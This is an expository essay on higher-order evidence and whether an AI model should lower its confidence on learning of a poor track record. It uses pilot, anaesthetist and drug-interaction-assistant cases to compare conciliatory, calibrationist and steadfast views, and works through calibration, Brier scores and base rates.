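# Higher-order evidence and AI confidence: should a model become less sure when it learns it may be unreliable?

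## What higher-order evidence is, and what an AI's confidence could mean

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has judged, or can judge, the evidence on some question. A doctor at the end of a double shift has such evidence when she learns that tired doctors misread scans. So does a forecaster who looks up how her old forecasts turned out. According to Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, philosophers began to discuss it under this name in the 2000s, in debates about what to do when an equally capable person looks at the same facts and disagrees. They still dispute whether such evidence should change one's answer to the original question. An AI model can face the same problem when it learns how often its past answers were wrong.

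In the standard example, from Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational*, a pilot does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. In Schoenfield's version, the pilot, Aisha, has gauges, dials and maps that support 0.99 confidence that she has enough fuel, and she reaches that conclusion. Then she checks her altitude. She knows that pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this height reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time. How confident should she now be that she has enough fuel?

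The gauges, dials and maps are Aisha's first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on how far she can trust her calculation but not on whether the fuel will last. (Altitude does affect how fast an engine burns fuel, but suppose her calculation already allowed for that.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* collects two observations that illustrate the difference. Someone reading the same gauges from the ground would have no reason to revise their conclusion on learning how high Aisha is flying. And if Aisha had concluded that she had too little fuel, her altitude would have cast the same doubt on that conclusion, whereas first-order evidence about the fuel would favour one answer over the other.

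Most new evidence does not suggest that earlier reasoning was bad. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of an updated weather forecast, which may require him to be less confident of sun tomorrow even if he reasoned well from the old one. Aisha, however, has reason to suspect that she misread what the gauges supported from the start. The puzzle is that it seems reckless for her to stay very confident, yet her evidence about the fuel hasn't changed and still supports her conclusion. If she stays confident and also takes the risk of hypoxia seriously, she ends up in what philosophers call epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that your evidence does not justify it.

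The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate than this case suggests. Chen and Worsnip's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a new opinion poll, which is evidence about who will win an election and also, trivially, evidence that one's evidence favours a particular candidate. If everything of the second sort counted as higher-order evidence, nearly all evidence would. In another example, Sherlock Holmes says that the clues support the priest's guilt. Strictly, his remark is about the clues, but because he is so reliable, it also gives some reason to think that the priest did it. Chen and Worsnip distinguish the two kinds by how the evidence affects belief. Evidence is higher-order with respect to a claim when it bears on whether belief in the claim is justified, and any effect it has on that belief comes from this. One fact can then be evidence of both kinds for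 the same claim, by affecting belief in two different ways.

One of their cases is closer than the pilot's to what a language model would face. A friend shows you from data on your past political predictions that you regularly overrate the evidence for outcomes you hope for. You are now confident that an election will go the way you hope. Your brain is working as it usually does, and your only reason for doubt is the record of your past predictions, which is no evidence for or against any candidate.

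### An assistant with a poor record

In an invented case, an AI assistant answers pharmacists' questions about whether two drugs interact. It has given 400 such answers at 90% confidence, and 240 of them were right. It now answers a question about a new pair, again at 90% confidence, and someone shows it this record.

We also assume that the reference texts the assistant was given always contained the right answer, so the 160 errors came from poor judgment and not from missing information. Finally, we assume that the assistant overlooked real interactions about as often as it reported false ones. If nearly all the errors had been overlooked interactions, the record would favour one answer over the other, and so would also be evidence about the drugs.

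The record shows a failure of calibration, which is the match between confidence and frequency. An assistant with good calibration is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and in general, for every level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

At 90% confidence, the assistant should have answered about 360 of the 400 questions correctly, but it answered 240 correctly, or 60%. Bad luck does not explain the gap, because if the answers are independent, chance would move the observed figure by roughly five percentage points in either direction. The obvious fix is recalibration, which replaces a confidence level with the past accuracy of answers at that level, so 90% becomes 60%.

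Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, differs from calibration. It is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) illustrates the difference with an extreme example, someone who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This person has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration, because they are 99% sure of things that are false. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

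A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The assistant scores 0.5 because it gave all 400 answers the same confidence. Recalibration lowers every answer's confidence from 90% to 60%, so the score stays the same. A pharmacist would learn how often to expect an error, but couldn't use the new confidence to tell the 240 right answers from the 160 wrong ones.

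### Four things called confidence

So far "90% confidence" has stood for something unspecified. In a language model the phrase can refer to four different things.

First-order confidence is the probability a model gives its answer. A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, so when a question has fixed options (A for "they interact", B for "they do not"), a researcher can read off the probabilities of the two letters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured confidence this way, after using a separate set of questions to adjust the probabilities to match the model's accuracy. Free-form answers are harder to measure because different wordings of the same claim, such as "they interact" and "do not combine them", split its probability. First-order confidence also shows in how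 a model uses its answer. For example, an assistant that plans a dosing schedule around the interaction is treating the interaction as a fact.

A model can also give a self-assessment, which is a judgment about its own answer. The assistant gives one when asked whether its answer is right or whether the reference texts support it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models assessed the truth of their own answers with some reliability. He also warns against treating "correct" and "well supported" as the same thing. An answer can be false despite sound reasoning if the source is misleading, or true despite a bad inference. An accuracy record is therefore evidence about the quality of reasoning only to the extent that right answers and good reasoning go together. In the invented case, the good reference texts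 make sound reasoning more likely to lead to right answers, though a lucky guess would still count as right.

Stated confidence is the number or wording in a model's output that expresses how sure it is. Kumaran asked for it both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a choice among ten labelled classes. For many widely used systems, outsiders can obtain only this kind of confidence, because the companies that run them do not expose the underlying probabilities.

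The last candidate is behaviour, such as whether a model answers or abstains, looks something up, or asks a human before acting. Kumaran had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to send the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, which is reason enough to keep the four candidates separate. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), draws a related distinction between monitoring, where a system judges its own performance, and control, where it changes what it does in response. According to the survey, researchers have no settled meaning for "metacognition" and use the word for everything from confidence ratings to simply revising a draft.

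Philosophical views about higher-order evidence concern first-order confidence and one's opinion of one's own reasoning. To state them, we can suppose that the assistant's answer probability, its self-assessment and the number it gives the pharmacist are all 90%.

### Whether a model has beliefs

Saying what the assistant should believe assumes that it has beliefs. On one view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this behavioural standard into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and made 16 different requests about each case. Some requests were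 for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose decisions changed when formally identical choices were worded differently. In the best models, a single plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. The stated probability is therefore a good guide to what such a model will do, though it could still be a bad guide to the truth.

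Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything, and their tests cover only single decisions, not extended work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that the beliefs one might attribute to a model are less stable than those of people or animals, since a change of context easily alters them and models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. It is also unclear whether such beliefs would belong to the model or to a single run of it. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the probabilities they then gave came from differences in their reasoning. So the assistant's record comes from 400 separate runs of one model, while the new answer comes from a single run with its own reasoning. The pilot's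 case has a similar gap, because the 50% figure is for pilots at Aisha's altitude, not for Aisha in particular.

Agolli looks at the role a state plays. A model that asserts a conclusion under one prompt, and denies under another that its analysis supports it, has only produced two outputs, and we need not credit it with two attitudes. To count as a belief, the conclusion should serve as an unconditional premise in the model's further reasoning and guide what it does. The self-assessment, to count as a real judgment against that belief, should govern how the model qualifies its report and whether it asks for verification. These conditions are demanding, and whether a given system meets them is an empirical question. Even if the assistant has only one process that produces answers and another that grades them, its designers must still decide whether a bad record should change the answer probabilities,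 the grade, the number on the pharmacist's screen, or what the system does next.

### What the three views advise

On the conciliatory view, called calibrationism when only one person is involved, the assistant should lower its first-order confidence in the new answer to about 60%. On the steadfast view, if the assistant judged the evidence about these two drugs correctly, it should stay at 90% and still think that the evidence supports 90%. On the level-splitting view, it may stay at 90% while coming to doubt that the evidence supports that much confidence.

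The steadfast view advises believers to stay confident only if they reasoned correctly from their original evidence. Tal explains the reasoning behind this condition in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*. Either the believer made no error, so information to the contrary is misleading, or the believer did make one, so the original evidence already required a correction. On this view, an assistant that had misread its reference texts would not be justified in staying 90% confident.

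None of this settles what the assistant should tell the pharmacist. She has not followed its reasoning, and she will probably read "90%" as a claim about how often such answers are correct. One could consistently hold that the assistant should keep 90% in its own reasoning but report 60% to her, or give her the answer along with the record. Agolli allows for this, arguing that even when keeping a conclusion is the right response to a warning, the warning may be a decisive practical reason to qualify what one asserts, seek a check, or delay an irreversible step. Similarly, Aisha could land at the nearest airfield without changing her mind about the fuel, because the consequences of being wrong are so serious.

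Not everyone accepts that the two questions separate so neatly. It would be very irresponsible of her to set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen is among the critics of the steadfast view who take this as a sign that something is wrong with the belief itself.

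## The conciliatory view: lower confidence to match the record

The conciliatory view began as a view about disagreement. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race. You become confident that horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that horse B won. Before the race, you thought you were equally good at judging such things. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should now think it no more likely that you are right than that she is, even if you saw the finish correctly. If you favoured your own verdict each time, a long run of disagreements would make you confident that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked a result.

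Elga calls this the equal weight view, though it also applies when one person is more reliable than the other. Your probability that you are right should match the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement like this one. For example, you might know that your friend can't think straight in the heat and expect her to be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements. When you disagree on a hot day, you should then be 80% confident in your own verdict. Elga uses "before" to mean setting aside your reasoning about the question, since you may have settled it years before you met this friend.

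The view also applies to a single person. Elga considers someone who re-examines a philosophical theory she accepted years ago and now finds it false. How much her old opinion should lower her confidence in the new one depends on whether she would expect her past or present self to be right in such a disagreement. For the assistant that answers pharmacists' questions, the reason for doubt comes from its record rather than from a friend. Nobody has offered a rival answer about the two drugs, but the assistant has learned that the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right about 60% of the time.

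### The Calibration Rule

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether I should regard my own beliefs as I would regard the readings of an instrument, as more or less reliable signs of the facts. The principle he formulates for this purpose is the Calibration Rule. If I conclude that p is true on the basis of some evidence, then

my confidence in p = my prior expected reliability about p.

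White presents the rule as a consequence of the equal weight view. He explores its difficulties but does not defend it. Steel (2015) goes further, arguing in a dissertation that people should adopt the confidence that the higher-order evidence indicates, whatever the first-order evidence is.

White uses "reliability" to mean a propensity. A good thermometer tends to give accurate readings, even if by some fluke it has rarely done so. The assistant's record is therefore only evidence of its reliability. The difference hardly matters with 400 answers, but it does with five. If every level of reliability from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, five right answers out of five would justify about 86% confidence in the next one, not 100%. The word "expected" allows for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the developers retrained the assistant after the 400 answers, and there is a 50% chance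 that its reliability rose to 80% and a 50% chance that it stayed at 60%. Its expected reliability is the average, 70%, so it should be 70% confident.

Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a related rule that starts from a calibration curve, a graph of how often someone's opinions are true at each level of confidence. Where Cr is a person's confidence and PR is objective probability,

Cr(q | Cr(q) = x and PR(q | Cr(q) = x) = y) = y.

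Under Roush's rule, if you are x confident of something, and the things you are x confident of have a probability y of being true, you should be y confident instead. Roush defends the rule using the Principal Principle, that your confidence should match the objective chances when you know them. White's rule applies to someone who has drawn a conclusion, whereas Roush's takes account of how confident the person was, so it is closer to what engineers do when they recalibrate a model.

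### Reliability or rationality

One could also be conciliatory by matching one's confidence to what one thinks would be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a principle of this kind, Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n,

where Pr is the confidence that is in fact rational. Someone unsure what is rational should adopt a weighted average of the possibilities. Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, might think it equally likely that her gauges support 99% confidence that she has enough fuel and that they support 1%. The average is 50%, which is also the figure she would get from the reliability of pilots at her altitude.

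The two approaches sometimes give different results. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a doctor who learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes her miss important symptoms. She has no reason to doubt her reasoning from the symptoms she noticed, but she has good reason to expect her diagnosis to be wrong. The assistant would be in her position if it read every passage correctly but often failed to fetch the relevant one. A rule about reliability applies directly to such cases.

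Rational Reflection also runs into trouble with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Timothy Williamson. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings, whose single hand jumps from minute to minute. It is at 20, but her eyesight isn't perfect, so she should give some probability to 19 and 21 as well. Let us say that she should give 50% to the hand's true position and 25% to the position on each side. She does this, and she knows that this is how anyone in her situation should respond. But then she can work out that if the hand is really at 19 or 21, she ought to be only 25% confident in 20. Her average of the possibly rational levels of confidence is

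0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

She should lower her confidence in 20 from 50% to 37.5% according to Rational Reflection, but the example assumes that 50% was already right. Elga repaired the principle so that people defer to what a rational thinker would believe if she were certain she was rational. Others, including Christensen in his later work, concluded that we should aim for beliefs we think are accurate and worry less about whether we think they are rational.

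A rule about reliability also has a drawback. Because it does not address rationality, it leaves open whether someone may believe a claim while doubting that their evidence supports it. But it suits the assistant's case better, because the developers can count how often the assistant's answers were right and have no comparable record of how often those answers were rational.

### What a correction gains

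The Brier score measures how much the assistant would gain by following the Calibration Rule. It is the average squared gap between the assistant's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and stating 50% confidence every time scores 0.25.

At 90% confidence, each right answer contributes 0.1² and each wrong one 0.9². With 60% of the answers right, the assistant scores

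0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

It would have done better to say 50% every time. At 60% confidence, it scores

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

No other single confidence level would give a better score. If a proportion a of the answers is right and every answer has confidence c, the score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The second term is the penalty for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and it is zero only when c equals a.

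The penalty is the same for a mismatch in either direction. Suppose the assistant had given its answers at 60% confidence and 85% of them had been right. By the Calibration Rule, it should then become more confident, and raising its confidence to 85% would improve its score from 0.19 to about 0.13. A conciliationist should therefore be as willing to raise her confidence when she learns she is more reliable than she thought as to lower it when she learns she is less reliable. The conciliatory view can look like advice to be humble because philosophers have written mostly about reasons to lower confidence.

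A score of 0.24 is not much better than 0.25. Suppose that half of the 400 questions were about common drugs, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and half were about new drugs, where it is right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can state 90% confidence for the common drugs and 30% for the new ones. The common drugs then score 0.09 and the new ones 0.21, for an average of 0.15. Separating the groups improves the score by another 0.09, as much as the uniform correction did.

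It also changes some of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, 30% confidence in one answer is 70% confidence in the other, so the assistant should reverse its answers about new drugs. It would then be right on 80% of all the questions. With the uniform correction, it would keep its bad answers about new drugs and become less confident in its good answers about common ones. Lowering its confidence on common drugs from 90%, which was the right figure, to 60% doubles the score from 0.09 to 0.18.

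Past cases can be divided into more than two groups. A question about a new drug may also be about a blood thinner, come with a long reference text, or have been typed in a hurry by a pharmacist, and the assistant may have a different success rate in each group. This is the reference-class problem. A narrower group is more like the new case but contains fewer past answers. With only twenty answers, chance can move the observed accuracy by more than twenty percentage points either way, instead of five. If the group is narrowed to cases exactly like the new question, no past answers remain. A record therefore doesn't determine one correct figure until someone decides which past cases to count.

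### Base rates

A record can also mislead by lumping together different answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaacs argued in 2021 that estimates of reliability must take account of base rates, meaning how common the thing in question is to begin with.

A hypothetical doctor reads scans for a condition that 5% of patients have. She correctly classifies 80% of the patients who have it and 80% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have the condition, and she reports it in 40 of them. She also wrongly reports it in 190 of the 950 healthy patients. Only 40 of her 230 reports of the condition are right, or about 17%. If she were 80% confident in each of those reports because she is right 80% of the time, she would be far too confident.

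The drug example has so far avoided this difficulty because we assumed that the assistant's errors were evenly divided between missed interactions and false ones. An even division avoids it only if about half of the pairs really interact. If only 100 of the 400 pairs interacted, and the assistant missed 80 of them and reported 80 false ones, it would still have answered 240 questions correctly. But only 20 of its 100 reports of an interaction would be right, compared with 220 of its 300 denials.

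A defender of the Calibration Rule can reply that the relevant figure is your reliability when you have reached this particular conclusion. White already allows for this. As Sliwa and Horowitz explain in *Respecting All The Evidence*, once you have seen an instrument's reading, your confidence in it should equal the reliability you would have expected of that reading. For the doctor's reports of the condition, that reliability is 17%.

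Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the general formula. Suppose that before reading an instrument you gave p a probability of b, and that the instrument is right with probability r whether or not p is true. If it then indicates p, your new probability should be

br / (br + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

When r is 0.5, the result is b. So if someone starts out 80% confident of a claim, reasons her way to more confidence, and then learns that her reasoning was no better than a coin toss, she should go back to 80%. On a crude reading of the Calibration Rule, she should drop to 50%, but learning that her reasoning was worthless gives her no reason to discard what she knew before she started.

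### Setting the reasoning aside

Elga excludes any consideration that would require thinking through the disputed question again. When you and a friend get different results for the same multiplication, you may consider how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you had drunk, how sure each of you felt, and whether the calculation involved carrying many ones. But you may not consider every step of your working, because judging how likely those steps were to be right would mean redoing the multiplication. Similarly, the assistant may use the class of drug or the length of the text, but it may not define the group as "questions where the text proves that the drugs interact, as it does here".

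The principle behind this restriction is called Independence, and Christensen is its best-known defender. If someone gives you reason to doubt a piece of reasoning, you should assess that doubt without relying on the same reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz describe a case in which Anton, an anaesthetist, studies a patient's details and correctly concludes that dose B is right and dose A is wrong. Sam, the hospital cafeteria's chef, then tells Anton that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and that doctors under their influence choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither man has any reason to suspect this. Without Independence, Anton could reply that he must be immune, since he chose dose B and the evidence supports dose B. He could dismiss any warning in the same way, however good it was.

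Independence still allows you to favour your own answer in some cases. Christensen describes two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Suppose you get $28 each and your friend gets $280. You can favour $28 without redoing the arithmetic, because before calculating anything you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as crazy, she had probably made the mistake. Elga adds that if you learn that your answer strikes her as equally crazy, and you have no other reason to trust one of you over the other, you are back to even odds.

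Critics have looked for cases in which one ought to rely on exactly the reasoning that the principle excludes. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) adapts one from Thomas Kelly, in which a magazine editor named Max announces that the Black Death never happened. His colleague Rory normally considers him her equal on common historical knowledge, yet she seems clearly entitled to reason that it did happen and so Max is wrong. Christensen replies that she has other grounds for discounting him. Hardly anyone makes an honest mistake about something so well known, so Max is probably joking or has lost a bet. Justin prefers to narrow the principle so that it excludes only the reasoning that the warning puts in question. Rory may not argue from common historical knowledge, but she may use an article about the plague that she has just read. He admits that it is unclear where common knowledge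 ends. Christensen's reply seems better for this case, because it would be strange if Rory's right to believe in the Black Death depended on her having just read an article about it.

The idea that Independence is targeted is still useful for an AI. The assistant could reasonably object that an earlier version produced its record, or that the 400 questions came from a hospital with unusual patients, but not that the record must be irrelevant because its answer about these two drugs is correct.

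### Does the rule excuse bad reasoning?

Kelly objects that people who follow Independence ignore evidence. Anton's notes about the patient still support dose B. Worse, ignoring them seems to make it too easy to be rational. Sliwa and Horowitz develop this objection by adding a colleague, Anna, who looks at the same notes in the next room and wrongly concludes that dose A is right. Sam tells her about the mushrooms too. Under the Calibration Rule, Anton should be 60% confident in dose B and Anna should be 60% confident in dose A. Both have followed the rule perfectly, so in this respect it treats them alike, even though only Anton read the notes correctly.

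Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the warning, and that responding well to a warning doesn't guarantee that someone is rational overall. Anna responded correctly to the warning, but she had already made a mistake in her first step, so her final opinion is still worse than Anton's.

Sliwa and Horowitz think more needs fixing, and they support this with a case that involves no warning. A woman with an excellent record and no reason to doubt herself considers evidence that supports some claim to degree 0.8. For once, she misreads the evidence and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. Her confidence satisfies the Calibration Rule because her expected reliability is 0.8, but it isn't rational, since it rests on a misreading and her good record doesn't change that.

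Under their alternative, Evidential Calibration, what the first-order evidence actually favours determines which answer to believe, and one's expected reliability determines how confident to be. Anton and Anna should then both be 60% confident in dose B. Anton's reading of the notes matters again, and so does Sam's confession.

This is a better account of what makes an opinion rational, but it is less useful as an instruction. Anna thinks that the notes favour dose A, so if she tries to follow Evidential Calibration she will become 60% confident in dose A, as before. Similarly, the assistant's developers can lower its confidence from 90% to 60% using only its answer and its record, but they can't program it to put its confidence in whichever answer the texts really support, because its 160 errors show that it can't always tell which answer that is.

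### Warnings that mislead good reasoners

Horowitz and Schoenfield raise a different objection, that higher-order evidence predictably misleads anyone who reasons well. Before take-off, an ideally rational pilot expects her gauges to be a good guide to how much fuel she has. She can also foresee that taking account of a hypoxia warning would only move her away from what the gauges support. She therefore expects to be more accurate if she ignores the warning.

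Schoenfield explains the problem in terms of conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule that one's confidence in a claim after learning new evidence should equal the probability one had already given the claim on the supposition of that evidence. Before takeoff, the pilot thinks that certain readings would make it very likely that she had enough fuel, regardless of how well her brain was working in the air. So if she later sees those readings, learns that her brain may be impaired, and conditionalizes, she stays confident. To become less confident, she must depart from the plan that looked most accurate before takeoff.

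Schoenfield responds by distinguishing two ways of judging a plan. If you need to leave the house at 10:30 and are always late, "leave at 10:30" is the best plan to follow, because carrying it out perfectly would have the best result, but "leave at 10" is the best plan to make, because adopting it will have the best result given that you run late.

We can use the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare two plans for the pilot. The first is to be as confident as the gauges warrant. A pilot who carries it out perfectly will be 99% confident in answers that are right 99% of the time, and will score 0.01. But pilots at this altitude reach the right conclusion only about half the time, so those who adopt this plan will be 99% confident and score 0.49. The second plan, going to 50%, scores 0.25 whoever adopts it. Trusting the gauges is therefore the best plan to follow, but going to 50%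 is the best plan to make for someone who may have hypoxia.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections from Horowitz. If we judge plans by their consequences, "have a sandwich before reasoning" could turn out to be an excellent plan, although it has nothing to do with what one's evidence supports. The best plan may also vary from person to person, so there may be no general case for lowering confidence after a warning. These are serious objections to a theory of rational belief, but they matter less to the developers of the drug assistant, who want a policy for this particular system and would welcome finding that it does better when it looks up a second source first.

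If trusting the gauges is the best plan to follow and lowering one's confidence is the best plan to make, which response is rational? Christensen argues that rationality requires both, but that the pilot cannot do both. Suppose her readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she learns her altitude, so she ought to believe it. She also ought to take the warning seriously and doubt her conclusion. Whatever she does, she will violate a genuine requirement of rationality. Christensen nevertheless thinks that becoming less confident is the best response.

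Saying only that two requirements conflict doesn't explain why lowering confidence is the best response. Leonard (2020) accepts the conflict but argues that it is indeterminate what the pilot should believe, and Knoks (2021) thinks that more than one response is permissible. The Brier figures offer one possible reason for Christensen's ranking, though it depends on how likely the warning is to be true. The pilot's expected Brier score is 0.24 worse at 99% than at 50% if her reasoning is impaired, and 0.24 better if it isn't. If those were her only options, she should lower her confidence only if the warning is more likely than not to apply to her. But she can also lower it part of the way. If the probability that she is impaired is h, her best confidence is 0.99 − 0.49h, so even an improbable warning justifies a small reduction.

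Schoenfield has since raised a problem for treating reasoning as just another instrument. The comparison requires the pilot to start out undecided about what her gauge readings support and then use her reasoning to find out. But if she is undecided about what they support, she should be equally undecided about her fuel when she first sees them. Then the readings on their own support neither answer, and there is nothing for her reasoning to detect. Schoenfield tentatively answers that the pilot's doubt was never about what is rational. From the standpoint of her snap opinion, the pilot defers to her considered opinion as she would to an expert's, and she stops deferring once she learns that she has hypoxia.

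### When a whole subject is in doubt

In the drug example, the developers could check the assistant's answers without relying on its judgment about drugs. Such a check is much harder in ethics. If someone challenges everything a person or a model believes about right and wrong, independence would seem to require setting all those beliefs aside, and it isn't clear what would remain to judge the challenge with.

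Elga discusses Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. He thinks Ann shouldn't give Beth's opinion equal weight. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she thinks Beth is wrong about most related matters, such as whether humans have souls. So she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

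Elga rejects the obvious objection that Ann should also set aside the related matters because Beth disputes them too. Once so much has gone, he argues, there is no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth. You can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not if you ignored the fact that the Earth exists. Ann may admire Beth's judgment in mathematics or film criticism, but Ann's ethical and political views bear on whether that makes Beth a good judge of ethics. For the same reason, nobody could simply apply the assistant's 60% on drug interactions to its opinions about euthanasia.

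Elga's reply has the odd result that Ann must concede more to someone who shares most of her outlook than to someone who rejects all of it. He accepts this and points out that people would still have to defer to others far more than they do now.

What the conciliatory view requires also depends on how one formulates Independence. If we must lower our confidence whenever we lack independent reason to trust ourselves, we will have to give up most of our moral beliefs, because few people could defend their moral judgment without relying on it. Christensen and Katia Vavova prefer a version on which we must lower our confidence only when we have good independent reason to think that we are mistaken. The drug assistant's 160 errors give it such a reason, but merely being unable to prove that one's moral judgment is sound does not.

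A model can get independent evidence about the reliability of its moral judgment without knowing the right answers. Suppose it judges each of 100 moral dilemmas twice, with only the order of the options changed, and contradicts itself on 40 of them. If each dilemma has one right answer, at least 40 of its 200 verdicts are wrong, so it cannot be right more than 80% of the time. A model that was 95% confident in all of those verdicts would have reason to lower its confidence, though not to favour one side of any dilemma over the other. This argument would fail if the model had to doubt everything, including the arithmetic in this example, because it would need the reasoning it doubts to respond. Philosophers have found no stable answer to doubt this broad, and some conclude that it can't rationally arise.

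## The steadfast view: a sound answer stays sound

A warning about someone's reasoning leaves the facts they reasoned from as they were, and the steadfast view is built on this. Suppose a model has just proved that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number, and

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k(k + 1) + 1.

Suppose a model proves that 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8 for every integer k. It reasons that either k or k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even, and four times an even number is a multiple of 8. The model then learns that only 240 of the last 400 proofs it gave at 90% confidence were sound. On the steadfast view, it should stay as confident as it was, because this proof is sound.

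### The entailment argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument in numbered steps, using a version of the pilot's case in which her readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. For the proof, it goes like this:

1. The model's evidence, here some basic facts about whole numbers, entails the theorem.
2. After the warning, its evidence still entails the theorem.
3. Reason requires us to believe what our evidence entails.
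4. So after the warning, reason still requires the model to believe the theorem.

The second step holds because new premises cannot undo an entailment. If the facts about whole numbers guarantee the theorem, they still guarantee it when we add that the model usually botches its proofs. Anyone who accepts all four steps and still thinks the model should lose confidence has to say that reason requires the model to break a requirement of reason. Christensen accepts this consequence, while a steadfast theorist concludes that the model need not lose confidence.

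In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies extends the argument to premises that are merely probable. His pilot is flying over Arizona and correctly works out that he has enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon. A faulty barometer then gives him misleading evidence of hypoxia. If there is a 97% chance that his figures for fuel and distance are all right, anything they entail is at least 97% probable. Hypoxia wouldn't stop him from reading the control panel, so the figures are as probable as before, and so is the conclusion.

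Smithies contrasts this with someone who sees a red-looking wall and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The wall would look red under that light whatever its colour, so its appearance is much weaker evidence that it is red. The hypoxia warning does not weaken the pilot's evidence in this way.

The third step is the weakest. The basic facts of arithmetic entail many theorems that nobody has proved yet, so the step implies that a mathematician who has no opinion about one of them is irrational. Titelbaum's *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012) accepts this kind of consequence and defends requirements of logical omniscience. Most people would rather restrict the step to entailments that the reasoner has recognised. But then the warning matters again, because it casts doubt on whether the model recognised an entailment or only seemed to.

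### Kelly's change of mind

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defended a steadfast view of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. He argued that if one peer has misjudged the evidence, their positions are not symmetrical, and the other may have reason to favour her own answer. Peers can differ in how well they judge a particular case, just as two chess players of equal skill don't always draw. On Kelly's view, which peer is being reasonable typically depends on whose answer the evidence in fact supports.

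He also suggested, though he didn't think the argument decisive, that counting a peer's opinion may count the same evidence twice. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. But if an insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, her age would add nothing. Similarly, if I have all the evidence on which you base your opinion, perhaps the opinion itself adds nothing. By the same argument, a model's record might add nothing when the model has the proof itself.

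This comparison fails because the model would have to assess its proof with the same ability that its record puts in doubt, whereas nobody has questioned the insurer's ability to recognise reckless driving.

Another of Kelly's arguments works better for disagreement than for track records. Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Kelly imagines a world where philosophers have the same arguments but all happen to agree, and asks whether a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here. It seems not, since the arguments are equally good in both worlds. But a model's error rate reflects its ability. If the model had got 380 of the 400 proofs right, it would probably have been better at proofs.

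In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) gave up the claim that a correct judge may ignore her peers. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently concludes that it is unsound, until the whole profession has rejected it. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, even though everyone else is wrong.

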